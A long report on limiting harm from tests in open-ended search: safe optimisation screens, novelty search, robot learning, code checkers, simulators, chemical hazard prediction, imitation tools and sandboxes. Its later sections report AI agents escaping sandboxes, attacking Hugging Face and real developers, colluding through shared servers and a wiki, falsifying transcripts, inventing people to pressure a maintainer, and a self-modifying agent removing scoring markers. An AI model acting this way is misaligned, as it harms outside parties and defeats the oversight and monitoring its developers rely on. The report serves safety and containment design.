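Uchida and colleagues tried safe CMA-ES on four standard test functions, with 5 or 20 numbers per candidate and 50 runs for each setting. In the first experiment, half of all possible candidates were unsafe. With 5 numbers per candidate, safe CMA-ES made no unsafe tests in more than 75% of the runs, while violation avoidance did hardly better than CMA-ES without any screen. With 20 numbers, safe CMA-ES made unsafe tests in the early generations on two of the four functions and then stopped making them. The researchers blame the small amount of data at the start. If an early unsafe test destroyed a laboratory's only prototype, the search would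 end before the later generations.

In a second, longer experiment, the median number of unsafe tests was zero on every function, while the other methods kept adding more. Even with a median of zero, nearly half the runs could have included an unsafe test. The extra safety also slowed the search, which needed almost twice as many tests on one of the harder functions. All the functions were artificial and free of measurement error, and the researchers leave safety functions with sudden jumps to future work.

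### Strings of ones and zeros

*Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to candidates that are strings of ones and zeros, which could record, for example, which drugs a combination contains. The distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ. The method, safe ASNG, fits a surrogate model to all earlier tests and estimates L as the largest change the model predicts from flipping one position. If a proposed string lies outside the estimated safe region, the algorithm flips positions until the string is inside.

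The experiments used four functions and strings of 10, 25 or 50 positions, with 25 runs per setting, and stopped any run that reached 100 unsafe tests. When high-scoring strings also tended to be safe, safe ASNG made no unsafe tests, although on one function with 50 positions it ran out of time before finding the best string. When high scores and safety were in conflict, it still found the best safe string. In that harder setting, the two rival methods, the same algorithm with violation avoidance and a method using a feasibility-first ranking, reached the limit of 100 unsafe tests on three of the four functions.

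If the estimate of L is so high that the safe region contains only strings the search has already tested, Safe ASNG lowers the estimate to the highest safety value recorded so far. Every string one flip away from the safest tested string then counts as safe.

For the programs discussed earlier, where harmless programs have a safety value of 1 and destructive ones −1, L is at least 2, so a correct screen never clears a new program. Under this rule, Safe ASNG would reduce L to 1 and clear every program one change away from the harmless one, including the program that empties the disk. The rule makes sense on a benchmark, where a stalled search is worth nothing, but with real hazards, a person should decide what to do when the search stalls.

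### Why novelty weakens a screen

All these screens are most reliable for candidates similar to those already tested, but novelty search rewards candidates for being different from them. It therefore keeps moving into areas where a surrogate model has the least data.

Suppose a search has tested one controller setting and measured a safety value of 2, where settings with values below 0 cause harm. A Gaussian process starts with a prediction of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every setting, and the correlation between two settings at distance d is e^(−d²/2). The search can now test one of four new settings. Assume that behaviour changes by the same amount as the setting, so each new setting's distance from the tested one is also its novelty score.

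| Distance and novelty score | Predicted safety value | Standard deviation | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.47 | Below 0.01% |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 49% |

A search for the safest setting would choose the first row. Novelty search ranks the last row highest, where the 49% chance of harm reflects little more than the model's starting assumption. A screen that clears every setting with a positive prediction clears all four, so novelty search would test the last one despite almost even odds of harm. Violation avoidance also clears all four, because the only tested neighbour was safe. A screen that rejects any setting with more than a 5% chance of harm leaves only the least novel one.

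More tests don't remove the conflict. Each test improves the model's predictions for nearby settings, but it also makes those settings less novel, so the search moves to settings farther away.

Unlike the example, real novelty search usually approaches unfamiliar areas gradually, because it makes random changes to earlier candidates. But it measures novelty by behaviour, while the screen often has access only to a candidate's settings. A tiny change to a walking controller's settings may make the robot fall for the first time, which is highly novel behaviour even though the settings looked familiar.

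In the earlier example with 200 tests and a 1% harm rate among proposals, a screen that caught 95% of harmful candidates left a 10% chance of at least one harmful test. If the same screen caught only half of them in unfamiliar areas, the chance would be 63%. A catch rate measured on familiar examples is weak evidence of how well the screen will work in a novelty-seeking search. A fairer check is to remove one family of known harmful examples from the screen's data, refit the screen, and see whether it catches those examples.

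### Robots that learn without breaking

An early attempt to limit harmful tests with the help of a quality-diversity algorithm concerned the iCub, a humanoid robot that costs around €250,000. Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, wanted a damaged iCub to learn to crawl again without damaging itself further. First, MAP-Elites built a map of about 1,500 ways of crawling in a simulation of the intact robot. One dimension of the map recorded the forces on the robot's body. The damaged robot then tried behaviours from the map, choosing each time the one with the highest value of

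expected improvement × probability of being safe

The damaged robot was also simulated. Without the safety term, typically about 29 of its 30 trials were unsafe. Adding the term lowered the median number of unsafe trials to below 10 for three kinds of damage and to 14 for the fourth.

That is a big improvement, but it still leaves far too many unsafe trials for a €250,000 robot. Part of the reason may be the formula, which lowers the scores of risky behaviours but doesn't rule them out. A behaviour with an expected improvement of 10 and a 30% chance of being safe scores 3, while one with an expected improvement of 2 and a 95% chance scores only 1.9. The map also came from an intact robot, and a movement that is gentle for that robot can be violent for one with a locked hip.

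*Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Reichenbach and Cully, 2022) describes a quality-diversity search that screens controllers for safety before testing them. A simulated six-legged robot had to learn to walk in every direction without leaving a circle of two-metre radius. Several neural networks, trained on the robot's earlier movements, predicted where each new controller would take it. The search ran its usual loop on these predictions and discarded the controllers predicted to lead out of the circle. The robot then tested the most novel of the remaining controllers. If it left the circle anyway, it stopped exploring and returned using a controller it had already tested.

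The averages over ten runs of 10,000 tests show a large difference:

| Method | Steps outside the circle | Resets by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality-diversity search | 908 | 54 |
| Search with the predictive model but no safety screen | 1,039.5 | 114 |
| Search with the model, the screen and the return rule | 1.0 | 0 |

This result is compatible with the argument about novelty because the danger here was a place on a map that the robot had from the start. That let the search choose the most novel controllers and still hardly ever leave the circle. A controller that walks a metre to the left is harmless in the middle of the circle and unsafe near the left edge, so the robot could save it until it was farther from that edge. The screen also permitted only movements roughly towards the centre. A controller that would snap a joint, however, is dangerous wherever the robot tries it.

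Lim and colleagues stopped favouring novelty when they added obstacles. In rooms with up to 15 columns, the search favoured controllers that would keep the robot far from danger and for which the neural networks made similar predictions. The networks' predictions differ most for situations they have rarely encountered, so this choice steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations. They think that favouring novelty might have produced slightly better collections of controllers but would have put the robot at greater risk.

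Diversity also improved safety. Lim and colleagues tried generating only controllers on which the networks agreed, but a generic method that produced a mixed list found a wider variety of walks, and the robot had to be brought back less often. They suspect that specialised lists gave the screen too little choice. A varied list is more likely to contain something the robot can safely do from wherever it stands.

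A year later, some of the same researchers tested the method on a real four-legged robot. In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (Smith, Lim and colleagues, 2023), the robot learned for two hours without a simulator or human help. It tried new controllers within half a metre of the centre and had to turn back beyond that. The run ended if it went farther than 75 centimetres. The researchers ran each version of the algorithm four times.

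Without the rule for turning back, the robot left the permitted area after about 100 tests on average, even with the predictive model and the screen. With the rule but no model, it made about 1,400 tests in two hours; with both the rule and the model, it made about 600. These last two versions produced equally good collections of walks. So turning back kept the robot in the area, while prediction mainly reduced the number of tests. Fewer tests also help safety somewhat, because each test could cause damage.

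Leaving the area broke nothing, so the experiment shows less about preventing damage than its setting suggests. Smith and colleagues protected the hardware more simply, by limiting each joint's range of motion so that the legs could not hit the body. The search could check those limits before a test without having to predict anything.

Very little other work tries to limit harmful tests in quality-diversity or novelty search. Nobody appears to have published results on either of the two benchmarks that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed in 2020. In the second benchmark, a novelty search must never test a policy that hits a wall. The experiment with the simulated six-legged robot comes closest to this. The spread of its results suggests that one or two of the ten runs accounted for nearly all the steps outside the circle, so most runs would have satisfied a similar rule. But a robot with a map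 of the walls has an easier task than a search that must discover what is dangerous.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

How strict a screen should be depends on what an accident costs. Suppose a test is worth b on average and an accident costs H. If p is the chance of harm, the test is worth running only when

p < b / H

If an accident does as much harm as 1,000 tests do good, the screen should reject any candidate with a chance of harm above 0.1%. In the novelty example, this would leave only the first setting. As the harm H grows without limit, the acceptable probability p falls to zero, and a screen that only estimates danger cannot establish that a candidate's probability of harm is zero.

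The value b is easy to underestimate in an open-ended search, because a rejected candidate might have been the ancestor of many useful ones. A false alarm early in the search can therefore lose all of those descendants as well as the candidate's own score.

Operators also make the screen stricter when an unsafe candidate gets through and breaks something, but they don't notice when the screen rejects a safe candidate, because they never test the candidates it rejects. Over time, this pushes screens towards rejecting too much.

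Sometimes the result is obvious. In Uchida and colleagues' experiments with 20 numbers per candidate, violation avoidance with a safe weight of 0.5 had to stop because it could no longer produce a candidate that passed. The result can also look like success. When they let safe ASNG build its safe region from many more old results, the estimate of L became too high and kept the search away from the safety boundary. Several positions in the string that should have settled at one drifted towards zero. An operator who saw only that the search was settling might have concluded that it had found the best safe string.

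No single setting avoids both errors. Safe CMA-ES has a parameter that raises the estimate of L when data are scarce. On one function with 20 numbers per candidate, a higher value reduced the number of unsafe tests. On another, where there had already been no unsafe tests, it only delayed progress. Users of a real system do not know beforehand which function theirs more closely resembles.

The operator should therefore keep a record of every rejected candidate and the estimate that ruled it out. If the search stalls, specialists can check the record for mistakes without testing any candidates. They may find that the screen has rejected a whole family of designs because of one accident with an unrelated cause, such as a loose screw.

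## Replacing a dangerous test with a harmless one

Besides screening its candidates, a laboratory can sometimes get the information it needs from a different test that cannot do the harm. These substitutes differ in how much of the original test they remove. Reading a program's code avoids running it at all, while making a milligram of an explosive instead of 10 grams removes most of the energy but not all of it. Removing more makes the test safer, but the result may then differ more from what would really happen.

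### Reading code instead of running it

Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. The simplest version searches the text for forbidden commands, but it misses any command that the program assembles from pieces while running. A stronger version follows every path the program could take. For the disk-cleaning program, it would work out every location the delete command could be given and approve the program only if all of them are in the temporary folder.

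No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would ever delete the staff's documents. Suppose one could. For any calculation P that touches no files, we could write a program that runs P and then deletes the documents. This program would delete them exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, meaning every question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

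The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", or questions with a time limit. A checker can find out whether a program would delete anything in its first million steps by simulating those steps without actually deleting anything. But the simulation can take as long as running the program, and guessing the result is unreliable. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) gives the example of a short script for a fast-growing mathematical function. A language model may predict that the script finishes within 30 seconds, but in the paper's test it was still running after an hour.

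A checker can still be safe without deciding every case, as long as the search rejects any program that the checker cannot prove harmless. Such a conservative checker would not clear a program that deletes a file whose name it reads from a website, even if the website only ever sent the names of files that were safe to delete. Linux uses a checker of this kind for small programs that users load into its core. A search can have fewer candidates rejected if it writes them in a restricted language, such as one in which the delete command accepts only names from a fixed list. However, it then cannot find any program that the language cannot express.

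A proof covers only the stated property on the machine as described. A program that deletes only inside the temporary folder can still destroy documents if that folder contains a link to them and the checker ignored links. The checker may also have bugs, as the Linux checker has had. Running cleared programs on a disposable machine and then looking for changed files outside the folder would help catch such misses.

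Many newer checkers have a language model read the code without proving anything about it. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) built one for a laboratory robot that moves liquids between small wells. The model compares the robot's code with 22 written rules, such as using a fresh pipette tip before touching a control sample. On 24 programs it reached an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of faulty programs the checker caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. With so few programs, a single mistake is enough to lower the score to 0.97.

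Setty and colleagues took 11 programs from official tutorials and a protocol library as correct examples, but two turned out to reuse a tip wrongly, so published code is not always safe. The checker detects only violations of its written rules, which mostly protect the data rather than people. If it misses a mistake, the robot finishes its run without an error message, and the search uses a contaminated result to choose its next experiment.

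### Simulating a physical design

A simulation uses equations and measured quantities, such as mass and friction, to calculate what a design would do. It can rule out a hazard if it includes everything that matters. For example, geometry alone shows that a 60-centimetre arm bolted to a table cannot hit someone standing two metres away. Usually, though, a simulation gives only an estimate, and engineers call the difference between the estimate and the real behaviour the reality gap.

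Some of the gap comes from deliberate simplifications. The solar plant simulator of Andrés-Thió and colleagues assumes perfectly flat and aimed mirrors and a clear sky, so they warn that it may overestimate a real plant's performance. Small errors matter more when robots handle chemicals. *SafeLab*, a set of simulated laboratory tasks for robots, starts from the observation that a slight error in position, force or tilt can cause an irreversible spill.

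A search makes the gap worse because it selects for the simulator's mistakes. The simulated safety value of a design x is

s(x) = f(x) + e(x)

where f(x) is the true value and e(x) is the simulator's error. By choosing designs with a high s, the search favours those with a large positive error. Suppose 1,000 designs would all drive a robot arm one centimetre into the table, and the simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one centimetre. About 159 of the designs will appear to clear the table. The best-looking one will appear to clear it by about 2.2 centimetres on average.

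Novelty search can favour such errors even when it ignores performance. Suppose a simulator checks for collisions 100 times a second. A leg moving at five metres a second travels five centimetres between checks, so it can pass through a three-centimetre rail without the simulator detecting a collision. If no earlier robot got past the rail, the search selects this one as novel and breeds more like it, even though the real leg would hit the rail at full speed.

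Ecoffet and colleagues propose studying the gap between simulation and reality with two simulators. The search trains its agents in the less accurate one, and the more accurate one stands in for reality. Their example is POET, an algorithm that invents obstacle courses along with agents to solve them. Researchers could change some of the physical constants in POET's simulator, or rebuild the courses in a more realistic one, and see which agents still work. This is much quicker than building real robots and courses, but Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully represent the move to the real world.

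The same arrangement could serve as a safety check. If the faster simulator clears 500 designs and the accurate one finds that 20 of them crash, the laboratory has found 20 misses without breaking anything. But this check can't reveal mistakes the two simulators share. If both leave out the stretching of a drive belt, both will clear designs that would fail because of it.

A laboratory therefore has to compare its simulator with the real machine. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) calls for measuring how closely outcomes in a test environment match those in actual use, including how much worse they get. An error rate from another robot would help little, because the gap between simulated and real outcomes depends on both the simulator and the machine. The laboratory can start the comparison with safe seeds. A real clearance smaller than the simulated one is an early warning that the simulator may miss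 collisions. Agreement on the seeds does not show that the simulator predicts collisions correctly, because none of the seeds causes one.

### Predicting a compound's hazards by computation

Software can check a proposed compound before anyone buys the ingredients. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a safety system for self-driving laboratories, in which algorithms choose experiments and robots carry them out. The system compares each requested compound with lists of controlled chemicals and ingredients for weapons, and it can block a synthesis that it predicts will produce an explosive. The robots start only after the plan passes logical checks and sensors confirm that conditions are right.

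Looking up compounds one at a time misses hazards that come from combining them. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* gives the example of bleach, which is benign alone but hazardous when mixed with certain other chemicals. Some systems therefore examine the whole reaction. The chemistry agent in *SciToolAgent* (2025) identified 4-chlorophenol as the product of phenol and chlorine, and warned that it was toxic. The safety layer in *LabGuard* (2026) tracks each container's contents, fill level and temperature, and can stop a robot from mixing incompatible substances or overfilling a flask. But if someone has put the wrong bottle in the rack, the layer will approve the action based on false information.

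Heat is easier to calculate. If a reaction releases Q joules and none of the heat escapes, the mixture warms by

ΔT = Q / (m · c)

where m is its mass in grams and c is the energy needed to warm one gram by one degree. Suppose a reaction releases 100,000 joules into 500 grams of solution with c = 2. The solution warms by 100 degrees, from 25 °C to 125 °C. If the product starts to decompose at 120 °C, it may release still more heat and run away. Doubling the amount of solvent would keep the temperature well below that point.

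The decomposition temperature of a new compound is itself predicted. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) uses a collection of 565 energetic compounds, a class that includes explosives. The measurements come from different sources, which adds noise, and the collection does not record the source of each one. A model trained on such data may do well on close relatives of the 565, but an open-ended search moves away from them. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that chemical models often extrapolate poorly to unexplored kinds of compound and that trusting them there can lead to hazardous conditions.

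General language models have also been unreliable judges of laboratory hazards. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* evaluated 19 models, and none of those tested on identifying hazards exceeded 70% accuracy. This result is a reason to measure a checker's accuracy, but it doesn't show how today's best models would score, because newer models have overtaken those tested. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends that safety never rest solely on one generative model approving another, and that there be separate controls, such as lists of permitted actions and physical limits on the hardware.

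Cameras can catch some hazards that the calculations miss. *Chemist Eye* (2026) reports 88% success at spotting possible hazards in a laboratory with three mobile robots. But a camera can detect a spill only after it has happened. The best early sign that a calculation was wrong is a small sample that warms up more than predicted.

### Giving an agent imitation tools

Some searches produce AI agents that send emails, move money or delete files by calling software tools. A laboratory can test such an agent with imitation tools, so that its payments and deletions have no real effect. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends doing this after tests in simulated worlds and before giving the agent any real access.

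ToolEmu, an early system of this kind, used the language model GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), an evaluation took about 15 minutes instead of about eight hours in a real test environment. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures it found as real risks, so nearly a third were false alarms. This figure does not cover risks that ToolEmu missed. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that ToolEmu can also set up situations in which the agent is likely to go wrong, to bring out rare failures.

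Language models that imitate a tool are least accurate when the tool changes something, which is where accuracy matters most. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models a tool's code, the current records and a request, then had them predict the tool's reply and any changes to the records. The models predicted the resulting records correctly at least 99% of the time when the request changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something, or 19–25% with their reasoning mode switched on.

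The scoring was strict because every value had to match, including some times from the computer's clock that no model could have known. Newer models may also do better. But some mistakes were plain errors, such as when one model replied that a task was already complete although the records it had been given listed the task as in progress.

A wrong prediction often came with a correct reply. When at least three values should have changed and the predicted records were wrong, four of the models still gave the right reply in 50–64% of cases. Neither the agent nor a person reading the conversation would notice the error. Finding it requires comparing the imitated records with those of a real tool running on harmless data.

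*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes other models that predict what a computer's terminal will display. Imgrund and colleagues show how such a model could approve a destructive script by accident. The script was meant to clear leftover files from a project folder, and it read the folder's location from a setting on the computer. The model's prediction relied on the setting existing, but it was missing on the real machine, so the script deleted the contents of a folder of system programs instead.

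Imitations written as ordinary code are often more faithful. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), the replies of such tools scored roughly three times as high as a baseline's on two measures of similarity to real replies. But code can also be wrong without anyone noticing. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes four faults in its own test environment. Because of one, the environment ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that tried to filter a database received all of it. Another kept agents from reaching records outside their task, which hid the misbehaviour the researchers wanted to measure. They found that fault only by auditing the environment for ways it might be protecting the agent.

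These faults can affect the final verdict less than one might expect. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It recognised 96.7% of successes when the agents used real tools and 91.3% when they used imitations. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases, but these were ordinary task failures, and the judge still missed one in eight.

### Making a very small quantity

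When computation cannot settle whether a compound is dangerous, a chemist can test a very small amount, which limits the damage even if every prediction was wrong. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, compared ways of making a dye in wells that each held 0.2 millilitres of liquid and about 0.2 milligrams of starting material. TNT releases about 4,200 joules per gram, so 0.2 milligrams of something equally energetic would release less than one joule, about as much as an apple falling off a table. The 10 grams at Texas Tech would have released around 42,000 joules at the same energy per gram.

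A small sample can seem misleadingly safe because it loses heat easily. A flask ten times as large in every dimension holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times the surface, so each square centimetre has to carry away ten times as much heat. A reaction that stays cool in a small well can therefore run away in a flask, and the first sign may be an unexpected rise in temperature at an intermediate size. Small quantities also offer little protection against a nerve agent that kills in milligram doses, and none against an organism that multiplies.

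Tiny tests can also fail without anyone noticing. In the dye experiment, two of the 28 wells gave no usable data, and the AI agent interpreting the results flagged both as possible failed sample transfers. In a hazard test, an empty well would look like a compound that does not react. Each batch should therefore include a substance known to produce a signal.

The dye laboratory's software checked every measurement the agent requested against limits that a researcher had approved, and refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes. These checks covered permissions, such as which wells the agent could use, while chemists reviewed the reactions. The researcher later raised the number of permitted measurements from 20 to 30. The interface could not amend an approved limit, so the change went directly into the database and bypassed approval. The change did no harm here, but a limit on the quantity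 of an explosive needs better protection.

The team then tested the agent again by replaying the recorded measurements instead of running new reactions. The agent chose which wells to look at and reached the best one at about its seventh choice, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. Replaying data is safe, but it only works for reactions that somebody has already run.

### Ten thousand proposed compounds

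Suppose a search proposes 10,000 new compounds, and 500 of them would explode while a chemist was making a few grams. These numbers are illustrative. The laboratory uses the cheapest checks first.

Written rules reject compounds with known explosive groups of atoms. They catch 60% of the dangerous compounds and wrongly reject 10% of the harmless ones. A calculation of the energy released then catches 70% of the remaining dangerous compounds and wrongly rejects 20% of the harmless ones. Next, a model that predicts stability catches half of the dangerous compounds still left and wrongly rejects 30% of the harmless ones.

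The laboratory can afford to make only 100 of the surviving compounds. It picks them at random and makes one milligram of each behind a shield. This test detects 80% of the dangerous compounds and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| Check | Compounds checked | Share rejected | Dangerous compounds left | Share of survivors that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 500 | 5% |
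| Written rules | 10,000 | 12.5% | 200 | 2.3% |
| Energy calculation | 8,750 | 21% | 60 | 0.87% |
| Stability model | 6,900 | 30% | 30 | 0.62% |
| One milligram | 100 | 5.5% | 0.12 on average | 0.13% |

If the laboratory had made grams of 100 unchecked compounds, it would have had a 99% chance of at least one explosion. After the three computed checks, the chance would still be 46%, so the milligram stage is necessary. Making grams of all the compounds that pass that stage would carry a 12% chance, and scaling up only the three most promising would reduce it to about 0.4%.

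These figures depend on each check catching compounds that the earlier ones missed. If the stability model had learned from the same data as the energy calculation, it might catch only 10% of the remaining dangerous compounds instead of half. Then 54 dangerous compounds would get through, and making grams of 100 survivors would have a 67% chance of causing an explosion. A third check of the same kind would help little.

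The 10,000 compounds in the example are also a fixed list, but in an open-ended search, a dangerous family that the checks miss can grow from one generation to the next. The laboratory should therefore send a random sample from every generation to the milligram stage, including compounds it does not want to use, and stop the search if the share of dangerous ones starts to rise.

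## Containing a test that has to be run

The chemist who makes those milligram samples works behind a shield, which limits what an explosion can reach but leaves the compound just as explosive. A sandbox similarly limits what a program can reach. In the formula for total harm, containment lowers the test harm H(x, t) but not the deployment harm D(x*), because the candidate is as dangerous as before.

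Barriers sometimes fail. If a barrier fails with probability q, the expected harm of a test is

H = (1 − q) · (harm inside) + q · (harm outside)

Suppose a search tests a destructive disk-cleaning program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Rebuilding the virtual machine costs $1, and losing the company's files would cost $1 million. If the barrier between the virtual machine and the real one fails once in 10,000 tests, the expected loss per test is about $101, $100 of it from barrier failures. Adding a second barrier that independently fails one time in 100 would reduce the total to about $2.

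The probability q also depends on the candidate. A program with a random mistake will hit a gap in the barrier only by chance, but an AI agent looking for a way out may find the same gap every time. If candidates that reach outside the sandbox score better, perhaps because they find the answers there, the search will keep them and breed more like them.

### Searches that evolve programs

Systems that evolve programs have mostly relied on simple containment. FunSearch's developers limited each program's time and memory and discarded programs that exceeded the limits. Their published code leaves out the sandbox, so anyone who reuses it has to supply one. AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, tests programs in stages, and only those that do well on easy problems go on to harder ones. This mainly saves computing time, but it also means many bad programs run only briefly.

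The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Its developers ran each version in a sandbox with a time limit and kept a record of every change. In one experiment, they wanted to stop it from making up results for tools it had not used. One version scored well by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect made-up results. The sandbox worked as intended, but the candidate could change something the scoring depended on.

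### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from copies of an unreleased research model. Each agent's task was to attack a piece of vulnerable software inside a sandbox and retrieve a secret code as proof of success. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it left out many of the safeguards it uses for customers.

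The trouble had begun weeks earlier, in reinforcement-learning runs. The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training | One team noticed some of this activity at around that time |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during an evaluation | Received an alert, investigated, and advised that the run need not stop |
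| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared server until it failed | Rebuilt the server, restricted access and restarted the evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | – |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the runs |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took login credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. That alert came 54 days after the first unintended internet access and six days after the intrusion ended.

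Stopping the run on 27 June might only have delayed the damage, because a stop helps only if somebody finds the cause before the restart. OpenAI halted the evaluations in early July but restarted them before the people in charge understood that the agents were communicating with each other.

Other damage was discovered later. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that two outside researchers searching the internet found 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German wiki, which the agents had used in May to exchange ways around their restrictions. An early count of the damage from such an incident is therefore best treated as a minimum.

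OpenAI says the agents' actions did not improve their scores. Many already had the secret code but kept going because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have missed the intrusion. Grading also came too late to protect Hugging Face, as any penalty does when the harm can be discovered only by running the test.

The agents were supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents exchanged messages on a shared server, and that about 700 joined the attack. The harm from one test therefore depended on the others. An agent that would have done no harm on its own could find stolen credentials in a message and use them, so adding up the expected harms of isolated tests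 would have greatly underestimated the total.

Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the server.

### The tests at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a different kind of incident later that month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had also switched off the model developers' filters against cyberattacks.

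The institute ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, though by the rule of three their true rate per run could be as high as about 7%.

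In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 had mistaken two unconnected developers for targets in the exercise. Testers therefore cannot rely on an agent to recognise where the test ends.

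On the morning of 28 July, an alert showed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The agents had been active for up to three days before the alert. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases only the vigilance of people outside prevented worse outcomes.

### What an approver should check

A test should have network access only if it cannot produce a score without it. If the test needs tools, staff can put them in the sandbox beforehand or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. Someone should also try to connect from inside the sandbox, because the real settings may differ from the planned ones. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which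 a model had reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had provided it. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident involving the same firm.

Many of OpenAI's research runs shared a login for an internal server. Giving each test its own login that expires when the test ends limits what a misbehaving candidate can do and shows which candidate did it. Separate logins are not enough if the test can reach the internet, where OpenAI's agents found working logins that other people had accidentally published.

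The approver should treat every service that a test can reach as part of the sandbox. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access for these tests, but later concluded that this was not enough because the tests could still reach shared services with wider access. Shared services also let one test leave something behind for the next. Staff can prevent this by giving each test its own copy of the service and deleting the copy afterwards.

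Limits on time, memory and spending work even when nobody is watching. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message exchange the longer they worked. But a time limit does little against harm that takes a second, such as deleting a folder. The number of tests that run at once also matters. More than 50 agents found the exchange within a few hours of the first message, and smaller batches would have left fewer agents to join it.

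Monitoring has to take place during the test and cover the tests most likely to go wrong. OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. The candidate must also have no access to the monitor's records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts, making it look as though they had run different commands. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. A separate record of network traffic would help settle whether a transcript or log had been falsified, and network traffic triggered the alert at AISI.

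Finally, the approver needs the name of a person who can stop the test at any hour without asking permission. That person also needs a rule for doubtful cases. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had traced the suspicious activity to the evaluation and still let the evaluation run. If the rule had been to stop until someone could explain the activity, they would have stopped the run in response to the alert. Such a rule causes some unnecessary stops, but pausing a computer test usually only delays it. Abruptly stopping a robot or a chemical reaction can be dangerous, so the plan has to describe a safe way to stop.

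### What OpenAI and AISI changed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which runs could resume. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network barriers, and it is isolating or replacing the services those machines share. It also trains models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

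OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the expanded system. First, simple detectors look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript to decide whether to call a person. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

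AISI announced three remedies. It is building finer network controls for its hacking exercises, and staff must now justify any internet access. It is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. It will also design tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task, and check that the intended solution works, because wrong instructions had made some of the July runs look unsolvable. According to iTnews, it has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts.

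### Whether the changes work

OpenAI's new barriers failed on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent in training that had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. The agent was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot and, after a successful trial question, sent 18 more.

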